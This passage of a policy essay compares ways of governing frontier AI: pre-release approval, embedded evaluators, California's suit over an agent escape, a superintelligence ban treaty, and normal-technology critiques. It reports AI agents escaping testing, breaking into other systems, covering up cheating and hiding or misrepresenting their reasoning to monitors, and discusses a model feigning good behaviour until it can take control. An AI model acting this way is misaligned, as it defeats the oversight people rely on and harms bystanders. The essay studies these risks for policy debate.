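These accounts are compatible, since a company can sincerely want a clear legal document and also prefer not to be sued over its more ambitious goals. The legal document is broader in one respect, because it covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not among the three capabilities that the Preparedness Framework fully tracks. The EU code requires developers to assess both risks, so the EU seems to have got OpenAI to cover them in its legal framework after it had left them out of the main part of its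 voluntary one.

This suggests that a law should specify at least some of a framework's contents. If the law only holds a company to the promises it chooses to publish, the company's safest legal strategy is to promise less.

### Approval before release

A stronger rule would require outside approval before a company could release a model. The United States has moved toward this without passing a law. In May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, expanded its agreements with companies to test models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order asking companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new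 models* (2026) describes this as a shift from the administration's hands-off approach.

The order explicitly creates no licensing, permitting or approval requirement, as Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* notes. But ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not let them return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a de facto licensing system. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls it the functional equivalent of a licensing regime and says Trump set it up in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress.

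The secrecy is a serious problem even for people who want licensing. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that only a select group of companies would see how the government planned to vet models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Trump in September to publish the framework, but by early November the administration was still refusing. The public cannot tell whether a model passed because it was safe, because the test was easy or because its developer had friends in the White House. This arrangement takes the final decision away from the company but gives nobody else a way to check it.

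Members of Congress have proposed putting approval on a legal footing. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three such proposals in December. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none is law:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
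- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models did unintended harm to third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act most directly addresses the problem of bystanders, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a financial reason to prevent it. The rule would do less about a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for. Requiring approval before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test.

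Nuclear power offers a rough precedent for the standards body that Hassabis proposed in July 2026. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American plant operators set up an institute that inspects and grades their plants. Operators have good reason to cooperate, partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a plant whose operator ignores safety problems. An AI standards body would be much weaker if companies could leave it or ignore its results, so its power would depend largely on government backing.

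### Embedded evaluators

Inspection could also cover the period before release. An embedded evaluator would work in the company's offices, examine the same models and data as its staff, and write separate reports. Unlike a tester who receives a finished model for a few weeks, the evaluator could see which alarms went off during training and what the staff did about them.

Karpf doubts that these evaluators would stay independent. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but banks admit supervisors because the government forces them to, under threat of heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much for similar work, the good ones will eventually apply for jobs at the company they are evaluating. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from that company's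 investors.

Karpf compares the likely outcome to the case of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He concludes that monitoring fails without government enforcement, but American law already required Enron to have an outside audit. Much of the trouble was that Enron chose Andersen, paid it and also bought consulting services from it. In 2002, Congress created a board to inspect auditors and stopped them from selling many other services to the companies they audit. A law that required embedded evaluators would need similar rules, because otherwise each developer could choose an evaluator that wanted to be hired again.

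Nuclear operators cover most of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget through compulsory fees, but the commission employs the inspectors, decides where they work and moves them after several years so that they don't grow too close to the plant. AI companies could reasonably pay for their evaluators in the same way, though this would not close the gap between regulators' and companies' salaries, which is much larger in AI than in nuclear power.

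Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The last criticism matters most. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's risk report in October 2026, so it is evidently willing to embarrass the company, but it could not have stopped Anthropic from going ahead.

A government that controlled the evaluators could choose them for their politics and end up with people who lacked the skill to find problems. Eastland reports that Trump administration officials distrusted the groups best suited to the work because many of their members had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. A law could reduce this risk by setting professional qualifications for evaluators and protecting them from dismissal over an unwelcome report.

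### California's suit against OpenAI

Courts can also impose rules on a developer, though usually after something has gone wrong. On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls over the Hugging Face attack. The case relies on two state laws much older than frontier AI: the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law.

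According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped their testing environment. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to other systems, including foreign government databases of health information.

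The complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control. If the court agrees that this misled people, companies' voluntary safety promises could become partly enforceable under consumer protection law, whichever document they appear in. That would make it harder for OpenAI to keep its more demanding commitments legally unenforceable, but it could also encourage companies to promise less.

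OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The undisclosed incidents may have been minor, but the attorney general's office says OpenAI refused to provide enough detail for it to find out. Even so, the state learned that these incidents had happened because it could demand answers.

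California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The total would depend on how the court counted violations, but an order to change its practices could easily matter more to OpenAI than the fines.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) also quotes him as saying that OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. It is fair to object that the lawsuit targets only one lab, but the fact that other labs have the same problem is also a reason for rules that cover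 all of them.

### Expertise and speed

Opponents of outside control reply, with plenty of evidence, that regulators know too little about AI and move too slowly to govern it. CAISI has to compete for staff with some of the world's best-paying employers, and its director, former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, was reportedly pushed out after four days. The June executive order then gave CAISI no role, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

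But governments also have knowledge and resources that companies do not. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework says that no private company can replicate the government's access to classified intelligence, its secure computing environments or its expertise in defending against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company can test whether its model gives accurate answers about a pathogen, but a government weapons specialist is better placed to judge whether those answers would help somebody build a weapon.

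A regulator also doesn't need to understand a model as well as its developer does. It can make the developer explain why the model is safe, then look for weaknesses in the explanation. Some duties need very little technical knowledge to enforce. An official can find out whether a company reported an incident within 15 days, or whether it continued a test after its own staff noticed suspicious activity. Regulators' lack of expertise is a much stronger objection to detailed technical standards, which could be out of date before they took effect.

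Ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department forced two of the world's most advanced models off the market. Governments can act this fast when they rely on broad existing powers and explain little. Writing rules, consulting people and giving companies a chance to appeal take longer, but these steps protect the public and the companies from arbitrary decisions. A law could settle most of this in advance by specifying what evidence a developer must provide and who can stop a release in an emergency.

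Under the proposal that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed, CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release, but it could not block one, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI had too few staff, more models could be released without a finished evaluation. Congress could reverse the default and require developers to wait until the evaluation was finished. That would make bystanders safer, but an understaffed agency could delay a useful and harmless model for months.

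## The case for stopping until safety is shown

Making developers wait for an evaluation helps only if the evaluation can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Some people think no existing test could do this for AGI or for superintelligence, AI much better than people at essentially every mental task. They conclude that even a well-staffed regulator would have to refuse permission to build either. They also conclude that developers should stop making general AI more capable until somebody can show it is safe.

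### Why the first attempt has to work

The best-known version of this argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods and understanding would kill everyone, no matter who built it. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

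1. Developers don't write a model's goals. Training adjusts up to trillions of weights until the model performs well, and nobody can read its goals from those numbers or set them by hand.
2. Rewarding good behaviour does not reliably produce the intended goal. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar contains energy, and people went on to invent sweeteners that contain almost none. A model that behaves well in training may likewise do something very different once it has more options.
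3. A superintelligence whose goals did not include human survival would probably end it, either to stop people from building a rival or as a side effect of using the world's resources for something else.
4. Developers can't find out whether their methods work on a superintelligence without building one. If the methods fail, nobody gets to try again.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test every part on the ground, but conditions in space are different and nobody can fly up to make repairs. An AI company can test a model that is too weak to escape its control, but it needs to know how a model will behave when it is strong enough to escape.

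If this is right, risk frameworks fail in the case that matters most. They manage risk step by step, so they rely on failures being visible and survivable. The Hugging Face attack was both, so OpenAI could respond by changing how it trains models. But a superintelligence that wanted to take control would have good reason to behave well until it could win, so surviving a series of small incidents would not show that we could survive the next one.

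Google DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity suggests a reply. If capability grows smoothly, models should attempt deception clumsily before they can do it well, and researchers can study the clumsy attempts. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this and still doubt that a remedy for clumsy deception would work on the skilled kind. Penalizing a model when it is caught deceiving might even teach it to hide its deception better. The disagreement is over whether lessons from models that people can contain will apply to models they can't, and nobody has direct evidence on this. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument gives good reason to doubt that current methods would work on a superintelligence, but it does not establish the near-certain extinction in their book's title.

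One can support a stop without that certainty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue in MIRI's treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. With about 8 billion people alive, that amounts to 800 million expected deaths. Estimates of this size are fairly common in the field. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent put a 10% chance on extinction or a similarly severe outcome from losing control of advanced AI.

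### From a six-month pause to a ban

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked all AI labs to pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Labs and outside experts were to spend the time agreeing on safety protocols, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk, who later founded his own AI company, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*, but no major lab paused.

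Amodei thought the letter asked for too much, since researchers could have done little with a six-month pause. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine that he refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little. The pause would have ended on schedule even if no one had learned to align a superintelligence.

The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence and sets conditions for lifting it instead of a deadline. The ban would end only once scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supported building it. The Future of Life Institute counted almost 65,000 signatures by the end of October, and the latest available count, from June 2026, is 134,015.

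The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama. Stuart Russell also signed, but described the statement as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*.

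The statement's preamble defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The statement would therefore allow a company to build an AGI that only matched humans. Scher and colleagues would stop development earlier, before anyone built an AGI that could automate AI research, because such a system might produce a superintelligence within months or a few years.

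The statement from Team Human, a campaign that YouTube creators launched in October 2026, makes a milder demand. Its signatories call only for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The campaign itself also supports a conditional ban, since *Keep Humans in Control of AI* endorses the conditions in the superintelligence statement. *Keep Humans in Control of AI* also asks governments to track AI chips and create a watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

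The Team Human campaign says its creators, who include Mark Rober and Kurzgesagt, have more than 300 million subscribers combined. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites a la* (2026) notes that this figure does not count signatures or unique people. The campaign also cites a poll in which 68% of voters backed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. That suggests wide sympathy, though a poll answer is weak evidence of what people would give up for these measures.

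### Warnings from inside the companies

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, after three years of research on training models there and at OpenAI. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he considered neither company responsible. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were stuck in a race to get there first. *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry to* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes his resignation as a call for a pause.

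Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, so he was not trying to raise their value, though he still had equity in OpenAI. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would eventually force it to skip steps in overseeing its models. He also said that models now routinely detect when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

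Two of Coxon's colleagues publicly confirmed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said researchers had only methods that "nudge AIs towards better behavior". Both still worked at Anthropic, so people can agree with Coxon about the danger without agreeing that they should leave.

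Jon Benton left Anthropic at about the same time, but his departure is weaker support for a stop. He complained of underinvestment in safety, which a company could fix by spending more.

After speaking to more than two dozen people, Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises their two main technical worries. The first is that reinforcement learning can teach advanced models to cheat for rewards and get around restrictions. The second is that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning and sometimes give deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

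Some of these insiders think the problems are fixable, while others want training to stop. One researcher expected models smarter than people to "be able to trick us successfully", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even at a cost, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

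Two dozen anonymous sources cannot show how many employees want a halt, but these sources had seen hidden reasoning in models that outsiders cannot examine. Such reasoning is a direct problem for any framework that depends on failures being visible.

### What a stop would require

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty led by the United States and China, with three main parts.

The first is a limit on the computing power used to train a model, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The limit is strict enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that used about four times the allowed computing power.

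Inspection makes the limit enforceable. Governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and put every large cluster in a monitored facility. Outside those facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size, running at half its theoretical speed, would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so anyone trying to break the limit sooner would need many more chips.

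The third part of the treaty would ban research toward more capable general AI, because better methods would gradually make the limit ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years it would have fallen by a factor of 81 (3⁴), so the same small cluster could match the original four-year run in about 18 days. Existing models would stay available, and work on specialised systems such as self-driving cars could continue.

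Countries that refused to join would face export controls on chips and then sanctions. The draft text also allows members to sabotage a dangerous project with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, to bomb its facilities, whether or not the host country has signed. Any attack would have to be proportionate and stop once the threat was gone. Even so, bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war, which is a serious risk to take based on an uncertain forecast.

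Scher and colleagues thought their plan would have worked if governments had adopted it in late 2025, but warned that progress could make it inadequate. The plan focuses on training, and they acknowledged that governments would need more invasive controls once a model existed that was dangerous to run. If the insiders who spoke to Axios are right, such a model may already exist.

### Verification, holdouts and lost benefits

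Amodei doubts that governments could verify a global pause. Verification under the treaty rests on the premise that frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, which come from few suppliers. This is fairly persuasive for large training runs but much less so for research, which a small team can do in an ordinary office. Scher and colleagues reply that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so intelligence agencies, interviews and whistleblowers could detect much of the forbidden work.

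Another weakness of the draft is that a surprise inspection of a suspected secret site would need the agreement of every member of the treaty's executive council. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Each would still have its own spies and satellites, as in nuclear arms control. But a nuclear treaty can fail a few times without global catastrophe, as when North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb. By Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning, a single secret superintelligence would be catastrophic.

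Opponents also argue that a stop would restrain only careful developers. Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House say the Future of Life Institute's efforts would cede ground to China. Musk signed the pause letter and then founded xAI, which shows how little a voluntary appeal binds anyone. Advocates of a treaty largely agree with this criticism of voluntary stops. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a deal between the two countries alone would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. They therefore want a global agreement backed by force.

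Whether such an agreement is possible depends on whether leaders come to see superintelligence as a danger to their own countries rather than a prize. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist yet. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* that the two countries began talks in September 2026, but letting each other's inspectors into data centres would be a much bigger step.

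A stop would also forgo benefits, and the exception for specialised systems would not preserve all of them. According to Daily Sabah, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem. Claude is a general model, and a treaty would prohibit its successors. Advocates answer that a stop only delays such benefits, while extinction would end them. That answer is strong for anyone who puts the risk near 10%, but weaker for anyone who thinks it is tiny, especially since people who die during a wait of several decades would never receive the benefits.

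### How a stop differs from pacing

Supporters of pacing and supporters of a stop both want safeguards to come before dangerous capability, but they disagree about what to do when the evidence is unclear. When Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a weapons threshold, it added protections and released the model. Under a stop, similar uncertainty about whether a planned model could escape human control would be a reason not to train it. The burden of proof would be on the developer to show that the model was safe.

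OpenAI's November proposal for shared capability thresholds goes partway toward this, since developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient. But OpenAI expects development to continue between thresholds, and its proposal does not address whether the public wants superintelligence. Under the Statement on Superintelligence, the ban would remain if the public did not support the technology, even if every scientist thought it was safe.

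The two approaches also end differently. A slowdown of the kind Amodei describes ends when safeguards have caught up with the next models, perhaps after a year or two. Scher and colleagues would wait until alignment researchers have built a record of success over several years and agree on methods that work for superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored development project. They expect this could take decades.

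The condition on alignment looks hard to meet. If nobody can test an alignment method on a superintelligence without risking everything, scientists would have to base their consensus on theory and experiments with weaker systems, the kind of evidence Yudkowsky and Soares distrust. They could reply that evidence from weaker systems would be worth more if researchers understood why the methods worked, much as engineers can trust a bridge design before anyone drives across it. Yudkowsky has also suggested using the time to make people more intelligent, which would give them a better chance of solving the problem. But the statement does not specify what evidence would be enough or who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, so a ban on its terms could last indefinitely.

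## The case that AGI is the wrong thing to govern

Pacing and a ban both depend on judging when AI becomes too capable to be safe, which some critics think is the wrong thing to judge. One group argues that harm and benefit come mostly from how people use AI, so governments should prepare society for it instead of trying to keep AI below a capability threshold. Another objects to AGI as a goal because it is vague and lets the companies pursuing it decide what is good for everyone else.

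### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the first view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI normal because they see it as a tool people can keep under control, and they expect it to change society over decades, as earlier tools did. They don't mean that AI is minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

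In their account, researchers first invent a better method, companies then build products with it, and people and organisations slowly change how they work to use them. Only the first stage can move very fast. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little effect on measured productivity, because factories gained little until their owners rebuilt them around production lines. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads are dangerous.

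If this is right, the arrival of AGI would not be a major event. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *At a glance*, a guide to their essays, that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. They also expect people to move on to work that machines can't yet do, so any definition of AGI based on economically valuable tasks would keep changing.

Their argument about misuse challenges risk frameworks more directly. Whether an ability is harmful often depends on context that the model lacks. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether a marketer or a fraudster will send it. Safeguards inside the model will therefore either block useful work or miss the attack, whereas email filters and browser protections work no matter who wrote the message.

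Phishing is a favourable example for Narayanan and Kapoor because the request looks innocent. But a request for detailed help with making a pathogen more lethal is suspicious in almost any context, and frameworks concentrate on abilities of that kind. Narayanan and Kapoor would still put the main defence at the point where somebody tries to buy the materials.

### Resilience instead of a capability line

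Like Altman, they call this resilience, but they would make it the main defence. Their May 2026 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, gives examples. Suppliers of synthetic biology products could screen orders more carefully, and trusted experts could look for gaps in the defences by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. Schools, hospitals and power grid operators could use AI to find their security flaws before attackers do. Many of these measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

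The alternative is nonproliferation, which limits who can have powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on releasing model weights. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this was feasible for nuclear weapons because building them requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no equivalent for AI, since the core techniques are widely known and rivals can match the leading models within months. A single breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat the policy. Nonproliferation would also leave more of the economy dependent on a few models, so one flaw could expose many products at once, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

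Supporters of a treaty would answer that specialised chips are the equivalent of uranium, but controlling chips does less to stop an ability from spreading once cheaper models have it. Even so, a lead of a few months still helps. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that government testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, so safeguards on frontier models can complement resilience elsewhere.

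They have also corrected the common misreading that slow adoption protects against misuse. They expect slow adoption to make the effects on jobs gradual, but an attacker doesn't have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator before using a new ability. The danger from misuse depends on whether that ability helps attackers more than defenders.

The weakest part of the case is political. Resilience needs money and cooperation from many public bodies, and governments have a poor record of providing either. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026) cites a 2019 report that put the cost of adequate pandemic preparation at $1–2 per person per year for most countries. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 flu pandemic, and governments never carried out most of them. Funding remained far from complete even after COVID-19. The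 paper uses this history to show how badly societies underinvest in protection, but it is also a reason to doubt a strategy that relies on such investment. Getting a handful of AI companies to adopt safeguards is probably easier.

### What the incidents of 2026 changed

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models, and that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions. They also say they underplayed how unevenly AI improves, and so underestimated how quickly it could get better at hacking.

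The first of these is a serious concession. In their original essay, they reassured readers that a system would have to prove itself on minor tasks before anybody trusted it with important ones. But during a test, OpenAI's agents took access to Hugging Face's systems that nobody had given them. Gradual adoption only protects people from systems that can't affect them until someone chooses to adopt them.

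Kapoor and Narayanan still regard the attack as mainly a security failure, and think known methods of controlling agents would have prevented it. But they don't consider control a solved problem, and expect it to need much more investment as agents improve. They would make companies liable for what their agents do and set standards for how AI companies are run, which they describe as a key way to pace the frontier. This brings them closer to Amodei than the word "normal" suggests. They still differ from him on what to do next, mainly because they expect extra money to achieve more if companies spend it on controlling agents than on aligning them.

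They also claim some support from the incidents. Rogue behaviour became public while agents were still bad at hiding it and far from able to do serious harm, as one would expect if AI progress is continuous. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, however, thinks the same attack unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

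Both descriptions could be accurate. The dispute is about whether the missing steps would also first appear in a clumsy, harmless form, and one attack that people survived can't settle that.

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discussed. They called a risk speculative if it might be zero and further research could find out, as with the asteroid YR4. Astronomers put its chance of hitting the Earth at about 2% in early 2025, until better measurements resolved the question. The evidence on misalignment from 2026 has mostly been bad news. Agents have communicated in secret, broken into other systems and covered up cheating. This makes it hard to believe that the risk of serious harm is zero, though it doesn't show that extinction is likely.

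Some people who dismiss forecasts of doom reach a similar conclusion. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but points out that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves now think Amodei's fear of agents taking over the internet deserves study.

AI's new abilities are harder to interpret than its misbehaviour. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* offers two explanations for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. AI may be close to superintelligence, or this ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. A sudden advance like this is consistent with the normal-technology view, which predicts that AI will affect society slowly, not that laboratory progress will be slow.

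AI research is a harder case for the framework. A company that builds AI can use a new model to work on the next one almost immediately, without most of the delays a hospital would face. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk given in July, Narayanan (2026) says the framework is correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any milestone in a lab would suddenly put everybody out of work. This is a reasonable position on jobs, but it is much less reassuring to someone whose main worry is losing control of the AI, since that could happen while the new models were still inside the company.

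### Objections to AGI as a goal

Other critics would object to pursuing AGI even if it posed no risk of catastrophe. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes six traps that talk of AGI makes worse, including the presumption that the goal is neutral between values, the routine exclusion of many communities and disciplines from choosing goals, and an "illusion of consensus". The researchers want the field to pursue several worthwhile goals, state each one specifically and involve more people in choosing them.

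The complaint about vagueness mostly fails as a criticism of risk frameworks. A threshold such as giving a novice meaningful help with a known biological weapon doesn't depend on what AGI means, and is already much closer to the specificity these researchers want. The complaint is stronger against companies' missions and promises. OpenAI's pledge to assist a careful rival that comes close to building AGI is hard to enforce when people can't agree on whether AGI already exists.

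In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres criticise the origins of the push for AGI. They trace it to a group of movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and trace those movements to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that old discriminatory attitudes survive in the effort to build AGI, and that companies use the language of safety and benefit to humanity to evade accountability. They would prefer researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks, which are easier to test.

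Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* questions whether the label tells us anything. The doubt is reasonable, because people in these movements disagree sharply about what to do. Some supporters of effective altruism helped build AI companies, and many others want to slow those companies down. The history may help explain why AGI attracted people and money, but it can't show whether a particular safeguard works. The charge about accountability doesn't depend on the history and needs a separate answer.

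The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, is more concerned with what talk of AGI does today. Its *AI's False Gods* (2025) describes AGI as central to how companies attract investment, and as lending a "veneer of inevitability" to debates about AI. The reasoning is that if one company doesn't build AGI, another will. AI developers use the same premise to justify being at the frontier. The premise may well be true, but each company that tries to build AGI for this reason also helps to make it so.

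### Whether future risks distract from present harms

AI Now's 2025 report *Artificial Power* also argues, according to a summary, that stories about AGI obscure structural harms and market concentration. Many critics believe that warnings of catastrophe have the same effect, by drawing attention away from workers, surveillance and corporate power.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. People read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without reducing their worry about immediate harms, which was greater to begin with.

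That is fairly good evidence that the two concerns don't compete in people's minds. It is weaker evidence about newspapers, research budgets or legislatures, where space, money and time are limited. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the agent attacks of summer 2026 got far less coverage than Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and his warnings of extinction. They believe such warnings are sincere but wrong and hurt the cause of AI safety.

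This doesn't show that Coxon took attention away from the attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor also explain that hacks are in the news every day and that this one did no known harm to ordinary people. In Gallup polls, only about 0.5% of people name AI or the advance of technology as the most important problem. There is so little attention to lose that a frightening warning may bring in people who would otherwise have ignored the subject. The experiments didn't follow anyone long enough to find out whether such people go on to care about surveillance or wages.

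### Who decides what counts as a benefit

The charge that companies define the benefit for themselves is much stronger. OpenAI promises that AGI will benefit all of humanity, but people disagree about what would benefit them. A model that halves the cost of legal advice is good for clients but may be terrible for junior lawyers. Anyone who judges that the model benefits humanity has to weigh one group against the other, which is why Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to treating the goal as neutral.

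Companies make this judgement both in their mission statements and when they apply their frameworks. Anthropic weighs benefits against risks in its own risk reports, and the people who bear the risks have no vote on whether the benefits justify them. OpenAI's directors likewise decide for themselves what the company's mission requires.

Letting customers judge a product for themselves still leaves bystanders without a choice. More precise thresholds would not solve the problem either, because a threshold describes a danger without settling who should accept it or what they should get in return.

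### Harms the frameworks leave out

The other criticism that survives is that frameworks leave out some harms, as OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a capability show. AI could make mass surveillance far cheaper, but living under constant observation doesn't count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition, which is limited to mass casualties and huge financial losses. Large job losses might be costly enough to count, but they would probably come gradually and governments could do something about them, so they would fail the requirement that a harm be immediate or irremediable.

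Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds don't cover surveillance or job losses either. Google DeepMind's exploratory level for manipulation comes closest to the harms these critics have in mind.

Some of these harms would not show up in any test of a model's abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of chatbots that answer questions about the news. Readers click through to the original articles much less often than they do from a search engine, which speeds up the decline of journalism. The damage depends on how many people use the chatbot and how newspapers earn their money, neither of which an evaluator could learn by examining the model.

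Risk frameworks don't have to cover everything, because other laws can deal with particular uses. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans some kinds of social scoring. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, notes that the normal-technology argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and labour displacement. What a company's framework leaves out becomes a problem when politicians treat the framework as a complete account of the risks.

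Concentrated power is harder to leave to other laws because risk frameworks can add to it. A company that restricts its strongest model to a few trusted customers may prevent attacks, but it also decides which hospitals and competitors get the best tools. Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously encourage competition and open models, and stay ready to change course. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligence harder to control if they are wrong about AI, and nobody can take back model weights after releasing them.

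## The case that restraint costs more than it saves

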